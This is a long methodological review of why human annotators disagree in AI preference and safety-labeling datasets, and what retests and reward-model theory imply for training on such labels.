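Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than from their mistakes. The amount of divergence doesn't establish this, because occasional mistakes could produce a similar amount. If every pair had a better answer and each annotator accidentally chose the worse one 10 percent of the time, four annotators would split on 34 percent of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴) and three annotators on 27 percent. The actual figures are 39 percent for MultiPref, with four annotators, and 24 percent for HelpSteer2, with three to five. Strong preferences for opposite answers are harder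 to explain as mistakes, though someone who misreads an answer may also dislike it strongly.

The argument therefore depends on the list of causes, which has no category for careless annotation. The "Errors" category covers mistakes in the AI's answers, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed but thought minor. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. Two AI answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a careful reader can usually find a plausible reason for a disagreement even if one annotator clicked at random.

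The study has no comparison group of pairs on which everyone agreed. If researchers assigned "verbosity" to those pairs just as often, the difference in length would explain little of the disagreement. The study therefore shows that most disputed pairs differ in some way that sensible people could disagree about, but not that these differences caused the disagreement. That explanation is still plausible, since Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators stood by most of their own explanations when they reviewed them.

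### Different questions and different answers

Annotators for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 judged answers to other people's requests, but in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries wrote their own. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, some on any topic, some on their values and some on a subject that was controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to the first message. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The models were told to stay within 50 words, so length, the most common cause of divergence in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, could have little effect on these ratings.

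In a survey before they rated the models, participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving each an average score between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model should align with their values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. People's backgrounds had some influence on which topics they raised, but people of varied backgrounds wrote about every topic. People's stated preferences correlated only weakly with their ratings of the models on the same qualities.

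As Jha points out, no two people in PRISM rated the same item. A low rating could come from a strict participant or a poor reply, and there is no second person's rating of that reply to help tell which. Kirk and colleagues also caution that slider ratings are less comparable between people than rankings. PRISM shows that people ask for and value different things, but it does not measure how often they would disagree about the same reply.

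A newer dataset, Community Alignment, allows this measurement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four answers and explained 44 percent of their choices in their own words. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same four answers. The researchers call this the first preference dataset with such overlap, but that overlooks MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ten annotators give a better estimate than four, though still a coarse one. If six out of ten prefer an answer, the population share could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent.

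Their main finding is that the answers people can choose from limit how much disagreement can be observed. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, they offered answers that reflected contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same everyday prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. On average, four ordinary samples from a model included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent, and they used this approach to build the dataset.

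If a grieving user wants religious comfort and all the available answers are secular, the annotators' choices can't show whether they disagree about offering it. MultiPref's 39 percent disagreement rate therefore depends on its prompts and the models that answered them as well as on its annotators, so it isn't a general rate of human disagreement.

### Safety ratings from a hundred people

Two safety datasets have far more annotators per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents both, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the first, 60 to 70 annotators from the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. In the second, DICES-350, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political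 content and policy violations.

The researchers removed 19 of the 123 annotators for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The same-label rule could also remove an honest person with an extreme threshold, but few careful people would rate every conversation alike, since experts rated more than 40 percent of them benign and about 20 percent extremely harmful. With 104 annotators left, an even split on a conversation is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

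Aroyo and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, then compared how much the members of each racial or ethnic group agreed among themselves. Latine annotators had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups, but White annotators agreed most, and multiracial annotators least, when agreement was measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. The two measures can differ because reliability coefficients usually correct for chance agreement and the share doesn't.

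In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes/no question with a scale from 0 to 100. They had 100 people in the United States rate how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer each of 150 prompts. They gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100.

A language model wrote eleven versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, at intended harm levels from 0.0 to 1.0. An algorithm then selected the final 150 prompts, with 64 percent at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and about 1 percent at each extreme. People's harm ratings rose with the intended level (rank correlation 0.59), and raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One disputed prompt asked which objects academic studies most often record in self-harm incidents.

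### What a bounded scale produces by itself

A graded concept with unclear borderline cases should produce disagreement in the middle of the harm range, but any scale with two ends would produce some of it anyway. On a scale from 0 to 100, if a prompt's average rating is M, the variance can't exceed M × (100 − M). At an average of 50, the standard deviation can be as high as 50. At an average of 5, it can't exceed 22, because ratings can fall only slightly below the average and a few high ones would pull the average up.

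To see how strong this effect can be, suppose people's underlying views have a standard deviation of 25 points for every prompt, and anyone whose view lies beyond an end of the scale chooses that end. When the average underlying view is 50, the recorded ratings have a standard deviation of 24. When the average is 0 or 100, the standard deviation falls to about 15, and the variance is little more than a third of what it is at 50. The ratings would show a clear peak of disagreement in the middle of the scale even though people disagreed equally about every prompt.

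Disagreement in PluriHarms peaks slightly above the middle level. The same explanation could still apply, because the levels are the language model's targets. If annotators found the prompts milder than intended, the average rating at level 0.7 could be close to 50. Also, the low disagreement at each extreme is based on only one or two prompts.

A fairer measure would divide each prompt's variance by the maximum possible given its average. In PRISM's survey, the standard deviation for the importance of value alignment was 26, compared with about 15 for factual accuracy and similar qualities. These are about 52 and 45 percent of the maximum standard deviations possible given their averages, so most of the apparent difference in disagreement comes from where the averages fall on the scale.

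People still agree about the clear cases: everyone who rates a trafficking request at 100 thinks it is extremely harmful. But the peak in disagreement at the middle of the scale could arise either because the concept has unclear borderline cases or because people disagree equally about every case and the scale can't show this at its ends. It would be better evidence of unclear borderline cases if people reversed their own answers mainly in the middle, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did with yes/no questions about categories.

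### How much annotators' traits explain

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the variance in ratings they could explain from the prompts and from the people:

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Prompt features, such as the type of harm and the values at stake | 0.273 |
| Annotator traits | 0.023 |
| Annotator traits and interactions among them | 0.069 |

The traits included age, gender, education, politics, experience of online abuse and three summary scores from psychological questionnaires. Annotators who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings. Those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings. Race and income had no significant effect of their own.

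An interaction among traits means, for example, that education affects ratings more for people with a certain outlook. Such an interaction still changes only how high someone's ratings are in general, which is close to a difference in threshold. A difference in criteria would mean that some groups worry more about particular kinds of harm. Li and colleagues found such effects, for instance for prompts about harm to children, but they were small.

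The figures for traits may understate the role of annotators. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation in ratings is between prompts, and an annotator's age can't explain why one prompt is worse than another. Ideally, the 0.023 should be compared with the variance between people, which is smaller than the total.

The figures may also be too high, because they rest on only 100 people. Thirteen meaningless traits, such as random numbers, would on average explain 13/99, or 13 percent, of the variance in 100 people's average ratings. If that variance made up a fifth of the total, the meaningless traits would explain about 0.026 of the total, slightly more than the real ones did. Thirteen traits also form 78 pairs, so there were many opportunities for an interaction to appear by chance. The statistical method penalizes extra predictors, but it treated each person's 150 ratings as separate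 evidence about the effect of traits, which makes the penalty too weak. Predicting new people's ratings would be a better test.

Either way, the results give little support to the idea that demographic group is the main reason people disagree about harm. Suppose two equal-sized groups differ by ten points in average rating, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. Group membership then explains about 4 percent of the variance, and a random member of the stricter group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group only 61 percent of the time. A developer who replaced a person's answer with their group's average would often be wrong. Language models predicted ratings better when given examples of the same person's other ratings. A ten-point shift could still matter for fairness, because it can change the majority on many borderline prompts. The sample was entirely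 American, so it can't show how much judgments differ between countries.

### Offensive or hateful

A three-label scale has the same problem with its middle label. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, three crowd workers labeled each post as normal, offensive or hateful, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the 950 posts in HateXplain's test set on which the workers disagreed. On 405 of them (42.6 percent), the workers split only between hateful and offensive. If workers chose labels at random with equal probability, 25 percent of disputed posts would split this way. On the other 57 percent, at least one worker labeled the post normal.

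Workers disagreed on 67.9 percent of posts labeled offensive, 50.5 percent of those labeled hateful and 35.5 percent of those labeled normal. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people have different thresholds for hate. But "offensive" is the middle label, so workers can deviate from it in two directions. If each worker had a 10 percent chance of mistakenly choosing each neighboring label, workers would disagree on 49 percent of the offensive posts and 27 percent of the others, even if they all had the same thresholds.

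The highlighted words are better evidence, and they count against the idea that when two workers disagreed, one of them had usually misread the post. The researchers measured overlap as the number of words that both workers highlighted, divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. Among pairs in which one worker chose hateful and the other chose offensive, 58.2 percent had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Highlights overlapped about as much between workers who gave different labels as between those who gave the same one.

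When annotators highlight the same words but choose different labels, the shared highlights don't show that they differed in threshold rather than criteria. Two people can highlight the same slur, one because of what the writer intended and the other because of its effect on the target. In a short post with a single slur, even a careless annotator would probably highlight it before choosing a label almost at random. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate thresholds from noise.

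Researchers can observe annotators' criteria directly by asking about them. For *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, researchers wrote 39 statements about a post, such as that it encourages violence or degrades people for who they are, and asked 170 annotators whether they agreed. Two people who agree with the same statements but choose different labels probably differ in threshold, or in how much weight they give to each statement. The survey used only one hateful and one neutral post, so it provides little evidence of how common each kind of disagreement is.

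### Disability harms

The clearest sign of different thresholds comes from *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a small Microsoft study. Its 175 prompts about disability, written with the help of disabled people, cover twelve categories of harm. In one, a blind person asks how to cook an egg, which is harmless unless the answer says to check it by touching the hot pan. Four annotators with experience of disability rated every prompt from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. One annotator's median rating was 2 and another's was 4, but the two ranked the twelve categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

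This is what the Rasch model predicts for people who share criteria but have different thresholds. But each category average covers at least ten prompts, so disagreements about single prompts can cancel out. Alpha for the individual harmfulness ratings was only 0.632, although different medians would also lower it. Kim and colleagues also report that annotators gave their highest ratings to categories close to their own experience. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.99, unless "categories" here means types of disability rather than types of harm.

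The annotators agreed less about the AI models' responses. Two annotators judged each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, and they disagreed about 27.2 percent of them, with an average kappa of 0.31. Kappa was lowest for responses that might express pity (0.09) or ignore a disability where it mattered (0.18), and among the highest for physical danger. Kim and colleagues suggest that people within the disability community disagree about norms on pity and erasure, so annotators may have applied different criteria.

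Annotators had the lowest kappa on pity, but they disputed responses most often in two other categories, denial of rights and advice about identity, at 33 percent each. They probably called few of the pity responses harmful, which by itself lowers kappa and may partly explain the low score. Harmful responses made up 17.5 percent of the undisputed responses, but 23.6 percent of all responses after a fifth annotator settled the disputes. A developer who discarded the disputed responses would therefore have underestimated the share that were harmful.

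### Thresholds, criteria, unclear tasks and errors

These findings can be sorted by the explanation that fits them best, though none of the datasets rules out the alternatives:

| Source of disagreement | Findings that fit | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Different severity ratings in DisaBench; hateful versus offensive posts; whether to answer or refuse | Different criteria for single items, or wavering near the boundary |
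| Criteria | Format, taste and ways of refusing in MultiPref; pity and erasure in DisaBench | Chance, with so few annotators per item |
| Underspecified tasks | Requests with two reasonable readings; how much knowledge to assume | Annotators' own tastes |
| Error | Mistakes in AI answers that some annotators missed; annotators whom DICES removed | Different views of how serious a mistake is; extreme thresholds |

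Verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in both preference datasets, could belong in any of the first three rows. Annotators may all value detail but differ in how much is too much. Some may care about brevity while others don't. Or they may picture different users, since someone choosing a gift in a shop needs a different answer from someone who enjoys reading about jewelry. Telling annotators who the user is would remove the third possibility. Hampton's experiments suggest that a brief description of the purpose may not be enough, but the participants were classifying furniture and tools, not judging what would help a particular person.

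MultiPref's annotators recorded which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, as well as which they preferred overall, so the dataset can partly test whether they disagree because they use different criteria. If two annotators agree on all three qualities but prefer opposite answers, they must be weighing the qualities differently, considering something else, or making a mistake. If they disagree about which answer is more truthful, one of them may just have missed a false statement.

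### What one answer per person cannot show

In DICES-350 and PluriHarms, everyone rated every item. Researchers can therefore split each rating into three parts:

rating = item's average + person's general strictness + remainder

Researchers can use these datasets to estimate each annotator's strictness well, even if people's ratings waver. If each of a person's ratings in PluriHarms varies at random by about 20 points, their average over 150 prompts varies by only 20/√150, or about 1.6 points. Researchers can therefore detect lasting differences in strictness without asking anyone to rate the same prompt twice.

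The remainder is hard to interpret because it mixes a person's lasting view of an item with momentary lapses and changes of mood. Suppose its standard deviation is 20 points. If all of it is lasting, people asked again would give the same ratings, but if all of it is momentary, the difference between a person's first and second ratings of a prompt would have a standard deviation of about 28 points (20 × √2). The first set of ratings could look the same in both cases.

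The same ambiguity affects Zhang and colleagues' diverging preferences and the split between hateful and offensive posts. An annotator who prefers the shorter answer may always want shorter answers, or may have found the choice close and picked one. Recruiting more annotators makes the estimated split more precise but doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because each annotator still answers only once.

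## Studies that ask the same annotator twice

When 60 percent of annotators call a text harmful, they may have fixed views that differ, or each of them may waver and say yes 60 percent of the time. Both cases look the same in one round of labeling, but asking the same annotators again can distinguish them. Annotators with fixed views all repeat their first answer, whereas a wavering annotator's two answers match only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

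Real populations usually lie somewhere in between. If W is how often one person's two answers match, and B is how often two different people's answers match, the share of the disagreement that lasts is:

(W − B)/(1 − B)

B is 0.52 in both populations above, but the lasting share of disagreement is 1 in the divided population and 0 in the wavering one. On the borderline items that Hampton and colleagues retested, 35 percent of answers went against the majority and 18 percent changed. That makes B about 0.55 and W 0.82, so roughly 60 percent of the disagreement was lasting. This figure rises when people remember their first answers and falls when they really change their minds.

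The difference matters to a developer because an AI system will regularly disappoint a large group in a divided population whichever answer it gives, while a wavering population would be about equally content with either answer.

### Judging the same AI answers again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a model had written one answer with access to the person's personal information and the other without it. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

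This is low for people judging answers to their own questions, especially since the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. However, some changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, because the 95 percent intervals overlap, at about 60 to 84 percent for strong preferences and about 41 to 74 percent for slight ones. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so B is unknown and the lasting share can't be calculated.

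### Four kinds of response

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, months apart, had almost no relation to each other. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion and had answered anyway, and called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, the paper that listed the pipeline's three assumptions, apply this idea to AI training data. They distinguish four kinds of response:

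| Response | What the annotator does | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference, because the task requires it | Different answers to the same item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers that change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
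| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task, or reads it differently from other people | Illogical ratings, or items that work differently for different groups | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, which may be weak | Similar answers across repeats and wordings | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated the same model's identical reply to an identical message more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 such pairs of ratings, with an average gap of 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

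One participant rated a model's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the researchers considered a non-attitude. Another participant rated a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. When someone rated a reply that merely repeated the user's message at 47 and 1, they called the difference an artifact. The only case they considered a genuine preference was a participant's ratings of 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection.

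The researchers selected these pairs because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that they can't use them to estimate how common non-attitudes are. The pairs also aren't all independent, since three of them come from the same three ratings of the greeting.

A wider search doesn't supply the missing rate. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar messages in PRISM. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of pairs in one analysis and in about 55 percent in another, which used a much larger pool. The second figure was nearly the same for loosely similar messages as for identical ones. Up to four models answered each opening message, so many of these pairs probably contain different replies, which people should rate differently.

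The classification is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified the pairs partly by type of content and by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 pairs about greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 pairs about subjective, value-laden or creative and practical requests. They take this as evidence that their categories capture something real. A participant who slipped with the slider while rating a greeting would have been classified the same way as one with no opinion. Someone might also rate a plain greeting lower when it appears beside a warmer one.

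### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated two similar prompts differently. They found seven pairs of prompts, which gave 673 observations, each one person's ratings of both prompts in a pair. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7 percent of observations on these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In each of the other four pairs, they expected one prompt to seem more harmful, but in 7.9 percent of observations the person rated the other prompt more harmful by more than 15 points.

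The three equivalent pairs produced quite different results:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Gaps above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, the largest gap possible. The first prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The annotators as a group rated the first 15 points higher, so they apparently didn't see the two as equivalent. The prompts about apps make a better test because their average ratings are almost equal. If each rating varied at random with a standard deviation of about 17 points, 22 percent of gaps would exceed 30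 points.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should seem worse, and some of these decisions are debatable. For instance, the researcher expected a question about self-injury to seem milder if the user said they wanted "to understand the risks to avoid them". An annotator could reasonably suspect that this was a cover story, or object that this version asked specifically for household items. But one annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version, which is harder to defend.

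The researchers also asked 15 new people to rate reworded items. Two of them changed a rating by 15 points or more, but the sample is too small to establish how common the effect is.

### What filtering would change

A developer might respond by removing inconsistent annotators. To study the effect, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy, measured how much a person's ratings varied within each theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. Traits such as age and politics explained almost none of the differences in this ratio between annotators.

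The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of one prompt. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms from prompts with a wide range of intended harm, so an annotator who carefully separates mild from serious requests about children will give varied ratings within that theme. A high ratio may therefore partly reflect careful judgment.

Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, but the scale's upper limit of 100 could produce the same pattern. For example, suppose two perfectly consistent annotators rank six prompts identically, but one is stricter. The lenient annotator rates three prompts about children 60, 80 and 100, and three about business 0, 10 and 20. The strict one rates every prompt 40 points higher, up to the limit,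 and so gives all three prompts about children 100 and the business prompts 40, 50 and 60. The strict annotator's average ratio is 0.06, and the lenient one's is 0.15. Dividing by each annotator's own variation doesn't remove this difference, because the limit affects only the ratings of prompts about children.

The 13 points are the gap between two groups of annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

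Ghafouri and colleagues also write that filtering changes the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, described in an appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, the label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6 percent is probably the sum of these two counts, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent. If so, filtering out the less consistent half would change 17 labels, or about 11 percent.

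Even 11 percent is higher than a developer should expect in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some labels, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison. Some of the remaining changes would come from removing lenient people, which in effect lowers the threshold for labeling something harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

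They also answer several objections, one of which is that the annotators were inattentive. They reply that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the rest could tell clearly harmless prompts from harmful ones. This makes constant carelessness unlikely, but someone rating 150 prompts can pass every check and still misread one or two. Their other argument, that instability in PRISM depends on the type of content, relies on the circular classification.

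Another objection is that models trained by RLHF work well, so the data must be good enough. They accept that unstable answers may do little harm in ordinary use, or that models may learn robust patterns despite those answers. But they note that evaluations of these models may rely on equally unstable human judgments. They calculate that repeating 5 percent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. That seems cheap for a direct estimate of W, and the case for repeating items holds even if their classification is wrong.

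### Inconsistent people and borderline items

Ghafouri and colleagues treat low consistency on repeated items as a sign of a non-attitude. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes a related way to monitor annotators. A developer shows them some items twice and can base their pay on how often their answers match, since a fully committed annotator should rarely disagree with themselves. The method allows for some honest reversals, and its advantage over checking against an expert's answers is greatest when preferences are nearly evenly split.

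Honest reversals are most likely in these close cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students contradicted themselves mainly on borderline items such as bookends, although they knew what furniture was. Their inconsistency seems to come from the item rather than from a lack of opinion. If a developer discards inconsistent answers, borderline items will lose the most labels, and the concept will look sharper than it is. Paying annotators for consistency could make this worse, because they could earn more by following a crude rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

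Even experts can label the same text differently the second time. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels. The new sequence of labels was similar to the old one but started one step earlier or later. The study had only one annotator, so it can't show how common this is.

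To find out why annotators are inconsistent, a developer could look at which items they judge differently the second time. If annotators are careless, they should reverse themselves on clear cases too. If they have no opinion, they should do so on items that give them little to judge, such as the greeting in PRISM. If an item is borderline, many annotators should change their judgment of it but not of clear items. Testing this requires several people to judge the same items twice, and neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed for that.

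In PluriHarms, large gaps between an annotator's ratings of equivalent prompts were rare for the clearly harmless questions about executives and common for the middling ones about apps. This fits the borderline explanation, though ratings near 0 also have less room to differ. That explanation is less likely to apply to the greeting, because hardly anyone would call the reply borderline. A person who rated it 10, 50 and 100 might still have said it was acceptable all three times, so the instability could come from turning a judgment into a number rather than from the judgment itself.

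### Answers built from a sample of considerations

Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, propose that people waver because they construct an answer each time they are asked, rather than retrieve a ready one. When deciding whether an olive is a fruit, for example, a person might think of a few considerations, such as that it is small and green like some plums, or that nobody puts it in a fruit salad, and go with the answer most of them support. A week later, different considerations may come to mind and lead to the opposite answer.

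In their simplified model, people sample up to seven considerations from a pool that everyone shares, and stop early if three in a row favor the same answer. They calculate that if 70 percent of the pool favors yes, people will say yes about 87 percent of the time. A person asked twice would then give the same answer 77 percent of the time (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13), even though nobody has changed their mind.

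The model also predicts that people will be more confident when more of their sampled considerations favor the same answer. In samples of seven from this pool, at least six considerations favor yes 33 percent of the time, but at least six favor no only 0.4 percent of the time. People who say no have therefore usually drawn a mixed sample and should feel less sure than people who say yes.

Koriat and Sorka had 33 students judge 100 pairs of items and categories seven times over two sessions a week apart. In the first round, students who gave the majority's answer had an average confidence of 85 out of 100, compared with 75 for those who gave the minority's. Those in the majority also answered faster, in 4.3 seconds rather than 5.2. When individual students varied their answers to an item, they were also more confident in their usual answer (74) than in their rarer one (63).

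Students repeated their first answer 89 percent of the time. They were more consistent on items where different students agreed more, with a correlation of 0.81. This is strong evidence that much of the inconsistency comes from the items.

However, the results count against a fully shared pool. If all students drew from the same pool, one student's answers would match each other only as often as two students' answers did, so W would equal B. On average, 79 percent of students gave the majority answer to an item, so B can't be above 0.79, but W was 0.89. Memory may explain some of the gap, because students answered four times in the first session, but lasting differences between people probably contributed too.

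The confidence results don't prove that people sample considerations. If people's thresholds shifted a little from day to day and their confidence reflected an item's distance from the threshold, their unusual answers would also come with low confidence. Koriat and Sorka themselves note that it's unclear what considerations would build up in favor of a "no", such as when someone decides that a chicken isn't a fruit.

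In another experiment, 36 students read short stories that made one answer seem more natural. That answer's share rose from 42 to 64 percent, and the majority answer changed for three of the ten questions, including whether dancing is a sport. Yet disagreement didn't fall significantly, which is consistent with Hampton's experiments on stated purposes. The context of a labeling task can thus change which label most annotators choose without making them agree more.

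If Koriat and Sorka are right, people construct every answer on the spot, even the stable ones, and an answer stays the same when nearly everything that comes to mind supports it. Constructed and genuine preferences would then differ only in degree, and a developer who removed the constructed ones would lose information. Asking annotators how confident they are might also be a quicker, partial substitute for asking them twice. The students' confidence in the first round predicted how often they would later repeat an answer, but only modestly (the average correlation was 0.37).

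### Categories that widen as examples become rarer

Wavering should produce about as many changes from yes to no as from no to yes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found changes that went mostly one way. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some students. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who kept seeing the same mix didn't change their answers.

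The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. When they made blue dots more common, people counted fewer shades as blue. People also judged more faces to be threatening once clearly threatening faces became rare.

The last experiment is the closest to safety labeling. People read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

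Levari later offered an explanation in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). According to range-frequency theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the other items. If texts are evenly spread, one that is 40 percent of the way from the mildest to the most harmful is also more harmful than 40 percent of the texts, so its apparent harm is 0.4. If serious texts become so rare that it is more harmful than 80 percent of all the texts, and position and rank count equally, its apparent harm rises to 0.6. An annotator with a threshold of 0.5 would now call it harmful.

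Results from later studies are mixed. In 2022 Sean Devine and colleagues reported a related effect among 419 young women, who were more likely to judge average bodies overweight after thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, an organization that replicates psychology studies, repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women. The effect was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant.

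The replicators blame low statistical power, because the design rarely showed the ambiguous bodies that matter most. That can't be the whole explanation, because their 95 percent interval for the effect, from −0.4 to 1.4, excludes the original estimate of 3.9, which came from the same design. People may also differ in how susceptible they are. Ammalainen and Eppinger report in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, don't show the effect.

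If the effect carries over to safety labels, annotators will widen their category of "harmful" as a model gives fewer harmful answers. The measured harm rate would then fall less than the actual rate, and a reward model trained on the later labels would penalize milder answers. A batch full of extreme prompts could instead make moderately harmful ones look acceptable. These predictions go well beyond the experiments, in which people judged items in quick succession without detailed guidelines. In visual search, people also overlook more targets when targets are rare, so annotators who scan long conversations for dangerous passages might miss more of them as these become rarer.

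A developer can check for such a shift by mixing the same texts into each month's work. Suppose annotators change 40 of 200 repeated answers. If 20 go from harmless to harmful and 20 go the other way, the annotators are probably wavering. If 35 go from harmless to harmful and only five go the other way, their threshold has probably fallen, or the guidelines have changed. Telling annotators to be consistent probably wouldn't prevent the shift, but adding enough clearly harmful texts to each batch might, since Levari and colleagues found that concepts didn't widen when the mix stayed constant.

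## Mathematical results on fitting one reward to people who disagree

Collecting more labels doesn't settle what a reward model should learn from people who disagree. Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems about this problem, mostly by assuming unlimited comparisons and working out which scores fit them best. Each theorem also assumes something about the annotators, most importantly whether a person who compares the same two answers again will always make the same choice.

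### The score gap for one pair

Suppose a share p of the votes on a pair go to answer A, and a Bradley–Terry model predicts a share P from the score gap. As the gap widens, the average loss changes at the rate P − p, so it falls while the prediction is below the real share and rises once the prediction is above it. The loss is lowest when P = p, which gives:

rA − rB = ln(p/(1 − p))

For a 60/40 split, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the developer stores only the majority's answer, p becomes 1 and the formula gives no finite gap.

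In practice a reward model learns from many similar pairs. Suppose each pair contrasts a cautious answer with a direct one, and 60 percent of people prefer the cautious answer. If one random annotator labels each pair, the model should learn a reward gap of 0.41. If five annotators vote on each pair, the cautious answer gets 68 percent of the majority labels, and the gap rises to 0.77. With 101 annotators per pair, it gets 98 percent, and the gap is 3.9. A developer who pays for more annotators but keeps only the majority label therefore gets a more confident reward model, even though people disagree as much as before.

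Like a soft label, the gap of 0.41 preserves only the share of votes, not who is on each side or how much they care. Tuning then treats the gap as an amount of reward, so a 60/40 split counts the same whether people disagree about a dangerous instruction or comma placement.

Once there are three answers, the model also can't set each gap between scores freely, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that one set of scores can reproduce all the vote shares only if the log-odds of the votes add up in the same way.

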